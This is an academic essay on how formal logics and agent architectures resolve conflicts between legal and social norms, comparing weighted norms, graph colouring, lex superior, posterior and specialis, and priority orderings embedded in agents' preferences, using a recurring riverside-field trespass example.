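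*Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation* (2017) describes how several outputs can also arise when norms form chains. In the river example, though, a missing or tied rank is enough to produce them.

### Adding up weights

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, propose assigning numerical weights to norms that a ranking leaves tied or incomparable. Their agent would choose the consistent set of norms with the greatest total weight. Their implementation ranks norms by weight alone.

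One test of the idea used a simulated robot vacuum cleaner in two rooms shared with a person who moves about and, in most scenarios, makes messes. The robot has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), do not interrupt people who are talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200), and do not injure people or allow them to be injured (40,000). It can suspend a norm for one time step, but this incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. Each step of delay reduces a penalty by 1%, and the robot plans its actions to keep the expected total penalty low.

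In the simplest scenario, the robot has only the cleaning norm. It cleans for as long as its battery allows, then suspends the norm to recharge. When it finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, at a cost of 2.97, to avoid a cost of 200. When it finds broken glass, it vacuums the glass up and accepts the damage, because leaving the glass for even one step would cost at least 5,001 in expected injury and dirt.

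In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but this may interrupt a phone call. It gives the warning and then leaves the glass on the floor forever. The expected penalty is 103.96, of which 100 is for the dirty floor. That is less than the 200 for damaging itself by vacuuming, but the result depends on how much future violations are discounted. If penalties fell by 0.5% per step instead of 1%, the dirty floor alone would add 200, and vacuuming would have the lower penalty. Kasenberg and Scheutz consider it debatable whether future violations should count for less.

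This trade-off is impossible under the lifting rule. If avoiding damage ranks above cleaning, the agent won't cause damage to clean up dirt, however much dirt there is. With weights, small weights add up, which can help break ties. Suppose each goal at the river has weight 10 and each desire that is not also a goal has weight 1. Apart from the shared rule g4, counting the entry as a violation satisfies g2, worth 10, while letting the walker go satisfies g3, g5 and g6, worth 12 in total, so the second option wins.

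But the weights have to be chosen carefully. If each of these desires had weight 6, g3 and g5 together would outweigh g2 even in fields far from any river, and the legal system would count no entry as a violation.

The four scenarios show that the method can produce sensible behaviour with weights chosen in advance, but not how to obtain good weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz did not compare the method with others. All their norms are obligations or prohibitions, so they did not test a conflict with a permission. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms.

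### Colouring a graph of conflicts

Joyce's master's dissertation, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2020, released publicly in 2025), looks for a good set of norms without listing all the candidate sets. The method represents each norm as a point and draws a line between any two norms that conflict. It then colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. No two norms of the same colour conflict, so each colour gives a consistent set.

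A scoring rule selects the colour to keep. It may count the norms of each colour, or count how often they outrank the norms they conflict with. The selected set need not be maximal, so a second version adds any remaining norm that conflicts with nothing in it. This corresponds to step 1's requirement that no further rule could join the set.

The river case does not fit this method well. Joyce assumes that permissions generally override obligations and draws no line between them, so the conflict would be left out before the colouring began. One could instead draw the normative agent's motivations as points, with a line between g2 and g6. But a line joins only two points, so it cannot represent the conflict among g2, g4 and g5, which arises only when all three are combined.

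Joyce tested both versions on random graphs of 16 norms, with 10 trials for each number of conflicts. The number of norms they kept was then compared with earlier results by Nir Oren and colleagues. When the score was the size of the colour, the method kept about as many norms as choosing the largest conflict-free set did, and more than dropping norms at random did. When the score was a ranking of the norms, it kept slightly fewer, but the second version removed most of that difference.

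Both versions kept fewer norms than Oren and colleagues' best method, which uses a "preferred extension", a largest conflict-free set that can counter every attack on its members. This is puzzling because a preferred extension cannot be larger than the largest conflict-free set. The earlier methods presumably treated the conflicts differently.

The number of norms kept is a poor guide to whether the agent kept the right ones. In the river example, both candidate sets contain two goals. Joyce therefore also measured how often the norms in the selected set outranked their rivals, with 250 trials for each number of conflicts. Adding the leftover norms made no difference on this measure.

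Two other versions of the method narrow a losing norm instead of discarding it. If one norm requires an agent to work from nine to five and another requires it to take lunch from twelve to one, the work norm can be narrowed to the hours before and after lunch. Narrowing the lunch norm would leave nothing of it, so the order still matters. In the fenced field example, the prohibition would be narrowed to entering fenced fields away from rivers. Joyce did not test these versions because counting retained norms does not show how much of each norm remains.

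## Can the priorities be derived from the norms themselves?

Boella and van der Torre simply state that g6 ranks above g2. A judge who lets the walker go will want a reason for that ranking, and lawyers traditionally give three. A norm from a higher source prevails over one from a lower source (*lex superior*), a later norm over an earlier one (*lex posterior*), and a more specific norm over a more general one (*lex specialis*). A ranking computed from such features is a derived priority.

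### Source, date and specificity

Lex superior requires knowing who issued each norm and how the issuers rank, and lex posterior requires knowing when each was issued. The six rules for the fenced field include none of this information, so only lex specialis can rank them as they stand. g2 applies in every fenced field and g6 only in those beside rivers, so g6 is more specific and ranks higher. Lawyers rank norms rather than goals, but each goal can take the rank of the norm it comes from. Specificity also puts the ban on killing a policeman in self-defence above the permission to kill in self-defence, and that permission above the general ban on killing.

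Specificity cannot rank two overlapping norms when neither is a special case of the other. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* (Relac, 2025) gives the example of a ban on stopping cars in front of military bases and a duty to stop at red lights. Both apply to a driver at a red light in front of a base.

Dates and sources often can't determine which norm takes priority either. In *The Expressive Conception of Norms*, a chapter of Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin point out that a civil code usually contains four to six thousand provisions. The same legislature enacts them all on the same day, so it is not surprising that some contradict each other.

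### Hierarchies of regulations

Alchourrón and Makinson's *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (1981), another chapter of the same volume, treats the question formally at an early date. A hierarchy is a pair (A, ≤), where A is a code of regulations and ≤ is a partial ordering of them. The ordering may come partly from the text, for example from cross-references, and partly from the powers of the bodies that issued the regulations, their dates and how specific they are. Alchourrón and Makinson expect the ordering to leave many pairs unranked. A judge can then extend it by comparing two regulations at a time.

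Sets of regulations are compared by their weakest members. A set C is at least as exposed (open to challenge) as a set B if for every b in B there is a c in C with c ≤ b. C is strictly more exposed if it is not empty and for every b in B there is a c in C with c < b.

A code "delivers" a verdict if some set of its regulations implies the verdict and every set that implies the opposite is strictly more exposed. Suppose a code contains only g2 and g6, with g2 ranked lower, and take the facts at the river as given. The set {g6} implies not V. Any set that implies V must contain g2, which ranks below g6, so the code delivers not V. Alchourrón and Makinson prove that no code delivers both a verdict and its opposite.

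If g2 and g6 are unranked, neither V nor not V follows from the code. The judge can then rank g2 above or below g6, and so reach either verdict, without contradicting any existing rank. Once the ordering puts g2 below g6, V cannot follow from any extension of it.

Alchourrón and Makinson point out a drawback of delivery. A code's highest regulations, on the rights of people under arrest, might contradict each other, while its lowest regulations deal with pets in public places. A contradiction implies everything, including the negation of every pet regulation, and nothing in the contradictory set ranks below the pet regulations, so the code delivers none of the pet regulations. A judge would first have to set aside the regulations that are irrelevant to pets. Maximal consistent sets avoid this problem because a regulation that plays no part in any contradiction belongs to every such set.

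Comparing sets by their weakest members can also hide the ranking that matters. Suppose g6 ranks above g2, and both rank above g4, the goal of sanctioning violations. The sets {g2, g4} and {g4, g6} then tie because g4 is the weakest member of both. The lifting rule that Hansen and van der Torre use avoids this by leaving shared rules out of the comparison.

### Permitting what nobody has forbidden

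A ranking can also matter for norms that nobody has issued yet. Two imaginary games about permission illustrate this. The philosopher David Lewis describes the first in *A problem about permission* (1979). Its players are a Master, a Slave and a bystander called the Kibitzer. At any time, some possible courses of events are permissible, and the Slave tries to ensure that the actual course of events is one of them. At the start, everything is permissible. When the Master commands something, the courses of events in which it does not happen become impermissible. When he permits something impermissible, some of the courses in which it happens become permissible.

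A permission makes some previously forbidden courses of action permissible, and Lewis's problem is to say which ones. Suppose the Slave has orders to carry rocks every day and to leave the Master's wine alone, and on Thursday the Master permits him to do no work on Friday. Presumably he still may not drink the wine on Friday or take Saturday off as well, but Lewis doubts that any simple principle gives this result. He also considers a list of commands from which the Master can delete items, but finds it too inflexible because a permission may partly undo several commands without fully undoing any.

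Ranked norms seem to handle this example fairly well. A permission to rest on Friday can outrank the order to carry rocks, but only for that day. It does not affect the ban on wine or the order to work on Saturday, since the Slave can rest on Friday without disobeying either.

In Lewis's game, the Master's latest command or permission takes effect, so lex posterior is built in. Permitting something that is already permissible changes nothing. Suppose the Master permits hunting on Saturday before he has forbidden any hunting. If he later forbids hunting all week, the Slave may not hunt on Saturday, because the earlier permission has no effect.

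Lewis sets aside the case of a slave with two masters. Bulygin's 1986 game, which Hansen and van der Torre describe, has two authorities. Rex appoints a Minister whose commands bind the subjects as much as Rex's, but the Minister cannot change what Rex has commanded or permitted. If Rex permits hunting on Saturday and the Minister then forbids hunting for the whole week, the ban holds on every day except Saturday.

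Bulygin saw this purpose in permitting what nobody has forbidden, because the permission limits what a lower authority can forbid later. The hunters' protection depends on Rex's rank as well as his permission, since Rex could have overridden a permission issued by the Minister. In Hilpinen's volume, Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish the two kinds of permission in a similar way. An authority can forbid an act that is only weakly permitted without any conflict, but forbidding an explicitly permitted act creates a conflict that a ranking has to settle.

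### Authorities, competence and redundancy

Boella and van der Torre turned Bulygin's game into a set of definitions. Each norm g has an authority, aut(g). The authorities have a ranking of their own, and each has an area of competence, which is the set of propositions it can regulate. As Hansen and van der Torre set them out, two conditions connect the norms to their authorities:

- If aut(g) ranks below aut(h), then the norm g ranks below the norm h.
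- If g has the form "if x, then y", then y lies within the competence of aut(g).

The first condition is lex superior, which does not rank two norms from the same authority, so dates or specificity could still decide between them. The second condition restricts y but not x. If the Minister is competent to regulate hunting, he can therefore regulate it on any day of the week, as long as the day appears only in the condition of his norm. Rex's permission keeps hunting permitted on Saturday, which the limits of the Minister's competence would not do.

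Boella and van der Torre also define two kinds of redundant norm. A norm is weakly redundant if removing it would not change the system's output, whatever the facts. Output here means obligations and prohibitions, so Rex's permission is weakly redundant until someone forbids hunting. A norm is strongly redundant if removing it would still make no difference whatever norms were added, at any rank, as long as the ranking of the old norms stayed the same.

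A norm is strongly redundant, roughly, when the other norms imply it. Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays is not strongly redundant, because once the Minister has banned hunting, the output for Saturday depends on whether that permission exists. If Rex added a permission of the same rank to hunt on Saturday mornings, the new permission would be strongly redundant, because the first already covers mornings.

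A county's permission to enter fenced fields beside rivers makes no difference while nobody forbids entering them. If a parish, which ranks below the county, later forbids entering fenced fields, the county's permission overrides the ban beside rivers, and a person who enters a fenced field there commits no violation.

This part of the theory is not well developed. Hansen and van der Torre noted in 2008 that nobody had studied the proof theory of such permissions, and in 2023 Olszewski and colleagues still left hierarchies and priorities for further research.

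### When the principles disagree

Suppose now that in 1950 the parish permitted people to enter fenced fields beside rivers, and in 2000 the county forbade them to enter any fenced field.

| Principle | Parish permission | County ban | Which prevails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lex superior | lower authority | higher authority | the ban |
| Lex posterior | 1950 | 2000 | the ban |
| Lex specialis | fenced fields beside rivers | all fenced fields | the permission |

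Under Boella and van der Torre's conditions, the ban has to rank higher because the county ranks above the parish. Goal g2 therefore outranks g6, and the normative agent counts the walker's entry as a violation. To exempt riverside walkers, the county would have had to issue its own permission.

Lawyers would probably agree about the ranking of authorities. According to Relac, the usual view is that a later norm never prevails over an earlier one from a higher source. Lawyers agree less about how to weigh date against specificity. Some hold that an earlier specific norm can sometimes survive a later general one, and Quintero, in a conference presentation, likewise says that the outcome in such cases depends on the circumstances. When the later rule is the more specific one, lex posterior and lex specialis favor the same rule. So if the county had issued both norms, the parish walker's case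 would be harder to decide, although one fewer principle would count against him.

Lex superior and lex posterior can also conflict. Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* formalizes a case from American commercial law. A woman has possession of a ship and wants to know whether her security interest in it is "perfected", meaning roughly that it holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, possession is enough. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, she needs to have filed a financing statement, and she has not. Lex posterior favors the Code because it is newer, but lex superior favors the Act because it is federal law and the Code is state law.

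Brewka writes the two laws as rules that can have exceptions. He writes lex posterior and lex superior as rules of the same kind, but their conclusions are about which law takes precedence. These rules and the facts alone yield no conclusion about the ship, because the two laws block each other and so do the two principles. He then adds a statement that lex superior takes precedence over lex posterior in this case. With this addition, his method derives that the Act takes precedence over the Code, and therefore that the security interest is not perfected.

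### What ranks the principles?

Brewka's added statement does not follow from the source, date or content of either law. *Logic Programs with Compiled Preferences* makes the general point that resolving conflicts between preferences requires higher-order preferences. These could conflict too, which could lead to a regress.

Applying the principles to themselves does not reliably settle which one takes precedence. Suppose a constitution lays down lex superior, and a more recent statute lays down lex posterior. Lex superior comes first by its own test because it has the higher source, but lex posterior also comes first by its own test because it is newer, so the conflict recurs between the principles. Brewka considers a related pair of rules, each of which gives the other precedence, and his method yields no conclusion from them.

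The regress need not be infinite. A judge has to rank the principles only when they give conflicting results in the case at hand, and can stop once a ranking goes unchallenged. But that last ranking has to be based on something other than the features that the principles compare.

Some jurists hoped that logic would determine which of two conflicting norms takes priority. Hans Kelsen argued in 1914 that the later norm must prevail because a legal system has to be a unity. As Relac explains, the usual reply is that a rule favouring the earlier norm would remove the contradiction just as well. Alchourrón and Bulygin gave a better argument, that this rule, known as lex posterior, is part of what it means for an authority to be competent to change the law. If new norms could not displace old ones, issuing them would change nothing. Yet an authority could have the power to change the law by explicit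 repeal alone. When a court found that a new norm conflicted with an old one, it could ask the legislature to confirm the repeal. This reply seems right to me only in principle, since few legislatures could keep up with the requests.

Kelsen later changed his mind and held that two conflicting norms can both be valid, according to Carpentier's *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*. In this late view, whether the law can resolve the conflict depends on "metarules" such as lex posterior, which a legal system may or may not contain.

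In Hilpinen's volume, Alchourrón and Bulygin say that the three principles cannot resolve every contradiction, and that judges sometimes turn to justice or to their own preferences. They argue that a judge who imposes a new ranking changes the legal system, because a norm that is always overridden has as little application as a repealed one. People tend to think instead that repealing a norm changes the law but ranking norms does not.

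Even a fixed order among the principles may fail to produce a usable ranking. Suppose one authority issues three norms, and a judge compares them by specificity first and by date only if specificity gives no answer:

- in 1950, a permission to enter fenced fields beside rivers;
- in 1970, a permission to enter any field at harvest time;
- in 1990, a ban on entering fenced fields.

The river permission ranks above the ban because it is more specific. The ban ranks above the harvest permission because neither is more specific and the ban is later. The harvest permission ranks above the river permission for the same reason. This ranking is circular, but a priority ordering has to be transitive. Comparing dates first and using specificity only to break ties avoids the circle, but then a new general rule always overrides an older exception.

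### A calculus that relies on dates

The Defeasible Deontic Inheritance Calculus, which Olson and colleagues published in 2024, gives dates this leading role. They designed it for following the norms of someone who keeps adding to them, such as a sister giving instructions in the kitchen. The calculus keeps a dated record of what she has said and infers from it what she now believes people must, may or must not do.

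The inferences follow a classification of acts from general to specific. If she forbids an act, she also forbids its more specific forms. If she requires someone to help cook, she also requires the more general act of cooking. If she says an act is optional, more general acts are not forbidden and more specific ones are not required. Each inference holds by default, but a contradictory statement about a relevant act can block it if she made that statement at the same time as the first one or later.

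Two of their theorems cover the river case. If the general ban comes first and the specific permission later, the permission creates an exception and the rest of the ban stands. If the specific permission comes first, the later ban defeats it completely. Under the calculus, the county's ban of 2000 therefore prevails, although the calculation does not use the county's rank.

Olson and colleagues conclude that lex specialis is a "red herring". When their calculus favours the more specific norm regardless of which norm came first, they find that the norms do not conflict, as with a duty to cook and a norm that makes helping optional. When a general ban and a specific permission do conflict, the later one prevails.

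This conclusion is surprising, since *The Lex Specialis Principle and its Uses in Legal Argumentation* (Zorzetto 2012) places the principle at the core of the Western legal tradition. The conclusion depends on letting dates settle real conflicts. That suits a sister who changes her mind better than it suits a legislature, which may pass a general law without thinking of existing exceptions. A court that preserves an old exception is using specificity to settle a real conflict, and the theorems do not show that this is wrong.

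The calculus also has trouble with norms that have the same date. If one is a general ban and the other a specific permission, each blocks the inference from the other, at least as the rules are printed, so the calculus implies neither that the specific act is forbidden nor that it is not. This would be a serious gap for a civil code with thousands of provisions from the same day.

The calculus also does not represent different ranks of authority. If one entered Rex's permission and the Minister's later ban as statements of a single legal system, the ban would override the permission on Saturday, contrary to the rules of Bulygin's game. Olson and colleagues leave merging norms from different people and institutions for future work.

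Olson and colleagues support the calculus with twelve theorems and short proofs, which use a small classification of cooking acts. Each theorem concerns two norms, although the rules can handle a longer stream. The calculus does not rewrite old norms when new ones arrive, so nobody has to track a long chain of edits. They were still implementing it in Companion, a software architecture for modelling cognition, and reported no test results.

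## What changes when the priorities are part of the agent's preferences?

In Boella and van der Torre's model, the priority ordering is embedded, meaning that it is part of the normative agent's own preferences. The agent prefers some sets of its motivations to others, much as a walker may prefer avoiding a fine to entering a field. The model avoids circular rankings because it does not compute the ranking from the norms.

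If the priority is derived, two legal systems whose norms have the same content, source and date must rank those norms alike. If it is embedded, one system may rank the goal of the river permission (g6) above the goal of the ban (g2), while the other ranks it below.

Boella and van der Torre call the ordering a characteristic of the agent and put few restrictions on it. It must be reflexive and transitive, rank a set of motivations at least as high as any of its subsets, and place goals above desires. None of these requirements mentions source, date or specificity, and the ordering may leave some sets unranked. (The printed condition on goals and desires also ranks a set above any larger set that merely adds desires to it, which contradicts the requirement about subsets. To avoid this, the preferred set must contain at least one goal that the other lacks.)

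### Agent types

The idea of an ordering as a trait of the agent goes back to work on software agents. *The BOID architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) presented a design with separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Their outputs can conflict, and each type of agent resolves these conflicts in a particular way.

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) uses two of these types in a programming language. A social agent ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and a selfish agent ranks them below. If one agent of each type stands at a fence far from any river, and both are obliged to stay out of the field but want to enter it, the social agent stays out and the selfish one climbs over. A social agent fulfils every obligation for which it has a workable plan, whereas a selfish agent may, in the worst case, incur every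 sanction in the system.

*BIO Logical Agents* (2008), by Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo, rebuilds the BOID agent types in defeasible logic, a logic of rules with exceptions. It concludes that the notion of a social agent either requires more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. A social agent may therefore be hard to implement, even though the type takes only one line to describe.

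In *Policy Management*, Boella and van der Torre likewise describe respectful and selfish agents that act differently on the same rules. The people with obligations in their examples also differ in this way. One complies to avoid a sanction, while another wants access to a computing resource so much that he takes it and accepts the sanction.

Unlike BOID, the theory gives the normative agent a priority ordering too. In BOID, obligations are a basic component of the agent that has to follow them. Boella and van der Torre define obligations through the motivations of the normative agent, so the normative agent needs its own way to resolve conflicts. A priority ordering can then make a legal system lenient or strict towards people who enter riverside fields, just as it can make a walker social or selfish.

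### One permission against two prohibitions

An ordering of sets can express preferences that a ranking of single rules cannot. Suppose a legal system has three norms about entering fields, and each gives the normative agent a goal about whether to count an entry as a violation (V):

- a: a permission to enter fields beside rivers (not V);
- b: a ban on entering fenced fields (V);
- c: a ban on entering fields where birds are nesting (V).

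The authority thinks access to the river matters more than a farmer's fence alone or the nests alone. But if a field has both, it thinks the two bans together matter more than access. Leaving aside sanctions and the restraining desires, the authority has the following choices when someone enters a field beside a river.

| The field has | Candidate sets | Preferred set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
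| a fence, no nests | {a, c}, {b, c} | {a, c} | not V |
| nests, no fence | {a, b}, {b, c} | {a, b} | not V |
| a fence and nests | {a}, {b, c} | {b, c} | V |

As before, a rule whose condition does not hold belongs to every candidate set.

These preferences meet all of Boella and van der Torre's requirements. For example, we can assign weight 3 to a and weight 2 to each of b and c, then rank sets by their total weight. The preferred sets have the higher totals, at 5 to 4, 5 to 4 and 4 to 3. This ranking is transitive and never places a set below one of its subsets.

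The lifting rule, which compares sets by the ranks of the rules they do not share, cannot give these three results. The permission a must rank above b to let the walker off when there is only a fence, and above c to let him off when there are only nests. Then a outranks everything in {b, c}, so the permission also wins when the field has both. This is true of any ranking of single rules, wherever the ranks come from.

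The extra expressive power comes from ranking sets, and an embedded priority has this power only because Boella and van der Torre define it on sets. A legislature could enact the weights 3, 2 and 2, and a judge could derive the same verdicts from them. But the traditional legal principles compare norms two at a time, so a priority derived from those principles starts as a ranking of single norms.

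Alechina and colleagues deliberately give up this expressive power. Their agents always prefer one higher-ranked goal to any number of lower-ranked ones. In their example, an academic has agreed to review papers, and late reviews for a major conference would damage his reputation more than late reviews for an informal workshop. The ranking can't be used to weigh the conference against two workshops, so the agent always puts the conference first.

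The agent has plans with deadlines, some of which it cannot carry out at the same time. Finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of plans. Alechina and colleagues therefore have the agent go through its plans from most to least important and keep each one that still fits. The time this takes grows only with the square of the number of plans.

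The shortcut can miss the best set of plans. Suppose three plans are equally important, and the first conflicts with each of the other two, but the second and third are compatible. The best choice is to carry out the second and third, but the agent may choose only the first.

This drawback probably matters less to the normative agent, which usually has only a few conflicting norms to consider when it judges a trespass. The design would also have to change before a normative agent could use it. Obligations and prohibitions are ranked by the sanction for breaking them, but a permission cannot be broken, so it has no sanction to rank it by.

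### Ranking outcomes

An agent can also rank possible courses of events without ranking its rules. In *Preferences, Paths, Power, Goals and Norms*, Oren, van Riemsdijk and Vasconcelos treat an obligation as a preference of its "creditor", the party that wants someone to fulfil it. The creditor prefers courses of events with fewer violations of the obligation. The person under the obligation may want to fulfil it only to avoid a sanction. This is close to Boella and van der Torre's principle that the normative agent's wish is the bearer's command, but here what happened determines whether there is a violation, without anyone deciding whether to count it as one.

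In an example from Oren and colleagues, a student wants to keep a library book for two weeks and avoid a fine, but the library wants the book back after one week. These two goals give him opposite preferences between some courses of events, so he prefers each to the other. They remove such cycles with "meta-preferences", each of which deletes one of two opposing preferences.

An authority can have the same problem. If it is the creditor of two obligations that cannot both be fulfilled, it prefers the course of events that fulfils the first and also the one that fulfils the second. A meta-preference then serves as an embedded priority. Oren and colleagues call their version crude, and would rather start with priorities between particular norms and goals and derive the preferences between courses of events from them. They also leave permissions for future work, where they plan to treat them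 as exceptions that temporarily prevent a violation.

*Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction* (Kowalski and Satoh, 2017) separates goals from preferences more cleanly. It translates "p is obligatory" into the goal "p or s", where s is an alternative such as a sanction. The agent must bring about one or the other, and a separate ordering of outcomes ranks p above s. For example, a motorcyclist has to wear a helmet or risk consequences that are worse than the discomfort of wearing one.

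The same method applies to conflicting obligations, as in Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France. He ought to join the Resistance, but he also ought to stay at home and look after his elderly mother. Whichever he does, he fulfils one duty and suffers the consequences of neglecting the other. The two outcomes may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better than the other.

Kowalski and Satoh count an act as obligatory if it happens in all the best outcomes. If those two outcomes are the best, he is obliged to either join or stay, but not obliged to do either one in particular. Hansen's cautious reading gives the same result.

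An ordering of outcomes can handle the fence and the nests by ranking "not V" above V for riverside fields with only a fence or only nests, and below V for those with both. But such an ordering does not include the norms. A walker who asked why he had to pay could learn from it only that the authority preferred this outcome. He could at least learn from an ordering of sets of rules that two bans had outweighed a permission.

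### Norms among other motives

One argument for embedding priorities in an agent's preferences is that authorities also act on goals that do not come from norms. In *Policy Management*, a provider of computing resources has goals about whom to count as a violator. It also has the goal that nobody damages its system, which it ranks above those goals and even above staying on good terms with a higher authority. Nobody enacted this goal, so lex superior and lex posterior do not apply to it. An embedded ordering can rank it together with the goals that come from norms.

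The same ordering settles conflicts between the normative agent's beliefs. If the legal system classifies fenced fields as property, but not fenced fields beside rivers, Boella and van der Torre rank the second belief above the first. A lawyer could derive that ranking from the second belief being more specific, but the model does not need a separate mechanism for specificity.

Making the priorities part of the agent's preferences also allows discretion. When the traditional principles cannot rank two norms, a court still has to decide whether the walker pays, and the agent's ordering can include the judge's own preferences.

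Authorities also differ in how they apply the same norms. Suppose two parishes enacted the same ban and the same river permission on the same days, but one regularly lets riverside walkers go and the other regularly fines them. On a derived priority, at least one parish is misapplying its own law. That may be true, but a walker deciding whether to climb the fence needs to predict what this parish will do, and attributing a different ordering to each parish helps with that.

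### Does the ordering explain the verdict?

Suppose a walker asks why he was fined despite the river permission, and the clerk answers that the parish ranks the ban higher. He learns little more from this than from the verdict itself, because for any single verdict there is an ordering that produces it.

Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, similarly object that, for agents built from beliefs, desires and intentions, one can say why a desire is active in a situation but not why the agent has it. They propose that agents rank values, such as safety or equality, and use those values to justify their goals. They call a ranking of values an "audience", because people with different rankings will accept different arguments. An attack on an argument succeeds with an audience only if the value behind the attack ranks at least as high as the value behind the argument.

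In the river example, the ban might serve the farmer's privacy and the permission might serve access to water. An audience that ranks access above privacy would then accept the argument for letting the walker go. This is a better answer than "the permission ranks higher", because the same ranking of values applies to other disputes and the farmer can argue against that ranking.

Bench-Capon and Modgil illustrate the method with a driver in Britain, where the law requires driving on the left. A stationary obstacle blocks the lane, and the relevant values are the progress and safety of the driver and any oncoming driver, and the safety of pedestrians. Keeping left means stopping or hitting the obstacle. If a car is coming, changing lanes risks a head-on collision, so most drivers would stop. If the road is clear, changing lanes serves both progress and safety, which the law is meant to promote.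 Mounting the pavement would get past the obstacle too, but it could endanger pedestrians. The driver therefore uses the values to decide both whether to break the rule and how.

The example concerns someone who has to follow a norm, but an authority could use values in the same way to decide which goal to give up. The ranking of values would then need its own justification. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest looking at the values that prevail in a society, for instance by searching for the ranking that best explains a set of court decisions. They also suggest looking at fables and parables, which people often write to recommend a ranking.

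Several rankings may fit the same decisions, and Bench-Capon and Modgil do not think that every agent must have the same one. A single ranking would impose its designer's view of morality, and some diversity may be useful. Their proposal therefore keeps the agent's preferences but moves them to a level where people are more used to arguing about them, which seems to me a modest but worthwhile gain.

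A defender of embedded priorities can also reply that the ordering serves mainly to predict verdicts across many cases. If the authority lets one walker off because it prefers {a, c} to {b, c}, it must let off the next walker in the same situation, unless its preferences change. But a walker can use the ordering to predict his own verdict only if it is public, as the normative agent's goals are. If he knows both norms but not their ranking, he cannot tell whether he will be fined.

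A different objection is that the agent's preferences may conflict with the law's own principles. If a county permits people to enter riverside fields and a parish below it forbids this, lex superior favours the permission, but the basic model allows the normative agent to rank the parish ban higher. One can reply that courts sometimes get such cases wrong, and that a model of what authorities do should be able to represent this. But in the basic model, this ranking cannot count as a mistake, because the agent's ordering determines which obligations and permissions hold.

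### Adding a norm

Embedded priorities also need to be rechecked when the norms change. Suppose a legal system contains only g2 and g6 and ranks {g6} above {g2}, so people walking by the river are not fined. It then adds a ban on dogs in playgrounds, which gives the normative agent a new goal, d. No dog is near the river, so d conflicts with neither g2 nor g6 and belongs to both candidate sets. The agent must now choose between {g6, d} and {g2, d}, which the old ordering does not rank. Both sets survive, and because they give opposite verdicts, it is uncertain whether a walker will be fined.

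Ranking every set separately would take a lot of work, because six motivations form 64 sets and each further motivation doubles the number. The lifting rule avoids this by comparing two sets only on the rules they don't share.

We can repair the model by requiring that adding the same rule to two sets never changes their ranking. This condition is stronger than Boella and van der Torre's requirement about subsets, which they say expresses a kind of independence among motivations. Under the stronger condition, {g6, d} ranks above {g2, d} because {g6} ranks above {g2}. Two bans can still outweigh one permission, since rankings by total weight satisfy the condition.

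The new condition excludes some authorities that one might want to describe. For example, a parish might think a verdict is pointless without a fine. It ranks the permission above counting a violation alone, so {g6} is above {g2}. But when a fine is also imposed, it ranks counting a violation above the permission, so {g2, g4} is above {g4, g6}. The original requirements allow this combination, and the new condition forbids it. I think the loss is acceptable, because without the condition a walker who knows that {g6} ranks above {g2} can infer almost nothing about what will happen to him.

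The repair deals only with norms that are irrelevant to the case. If the legal system adds a ban on disturbing nesting birds, someone still has to rank it against the river permission. Derived priorities can often be extended to the new norm at once, using its date or source, but embedded priorities can be extended only if the agent's preferences follow a general pattern. Agent types provide such patterns. For example, a social agent ranks a new obligation above its own goals as soon as it receives the obligation. But whether an agent is social or selfish doesn't determine how it ranks one norm against another.

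### Preferences that respect a derived ranking

A compromise is to let the agent have its own preferences but require them to respect a ranking derived from the norms. Boella and van der Torre's later work on hierarchies of authorities partly does this, since it fixes the ranking only between norms from higher and lower authorities. Similarly, Alchourrón and Makinson's judge may extend the code's ranking but not contradict it.

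How much this restricts the agent depends on what "respect" means. In a weak version, if the derived ranking places one norm above another, the agent must prefer the first norm's goal to the second's when it compares just those two goals. Together with the condition about shared rules, this settles every conflict between only two norms. The agent may still decide that the fence and the nests together outweigh access to the river.

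A strong version also requires the agent's ordering to agree with everything the lifting rule derives from the ranking of single norms. If the permission ranks above each ban, it then defeats both together, and the agent has discretion only where the derived ranking leaves a tie or a gap. Neither version can work if the derived ranking is circular.

The choice between the strong and weak versions may depend on the principle behind the ranking. Lex superior seems to need the strong version. If a county permits people to enter riverside fields, the parish should not be able to defeat that permission by passing more bans. When norms are ranked by date and a single authority has issued one recent permission and several older bans, it is less obvious that the permission should always win, regardless of how many bans apply or how important they are. The weak version would leave that decision to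 the authority.

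## How does an authority choose when a higher authority judges it in turn?

A county can influence a parish without ranking the parish's norms for it. It can let the parish reach any verdict but count some verdicts as violations by the parish. This gives the parish a motive to decide as the county wants, though it may have stronger motives to decide otherwise.

Boella and van der Torre analyse this arrangement in *Policy Management*, their 2003 paper on virtual communities, networks whose members share computing resources. A user wants access to a resource, a provider controls it, and a community authority sets the terms on which both joined. The user is subject to the provider's norms, and the provider is subject to the community's.

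Running everything itself would be a lot of work for the community, and its policies would tend to go out of date. Providers also know their local circumstances better and prefer to keep control of what they own. The community therefore can't force a provider to open or close a resource, and can only give it an incentive, such as the threat of exclusion.

### Predicting a prediction

The user acts first, then the provider reacts to the user, and then the community reacts to the provider. Before acting, the user predicts the provider's reaction. That reaction depends on how the provider expects the community to react, so the user has to predict this expectation too. Boella and van der Torre call this recursive modelling. The recursion stops at the community because nobody watches over the community.

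The user works with a profile of the provider's goals, desires, priority ordering and beliefs. The provider's beliefs may differ from the user's because the provider observes only some of what happens and assumes that everything else has stayed the same. For example, a user who deletes a file unobserved can expect the provider to still believe that the file exists.

The model assumes that each reaction affects only the agent who acted immediately before. The community can penalise the provider for sanctioning a user, but it can't cancel the sanction. The model therefore doesn't cover a court of appeal that cancels a parish's fine.

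### Optimal decisions

A rule is unfulfilled in a state if its condition holds there and its result does not. For a set of rules R and a state s, the set of unfulfilled rules is

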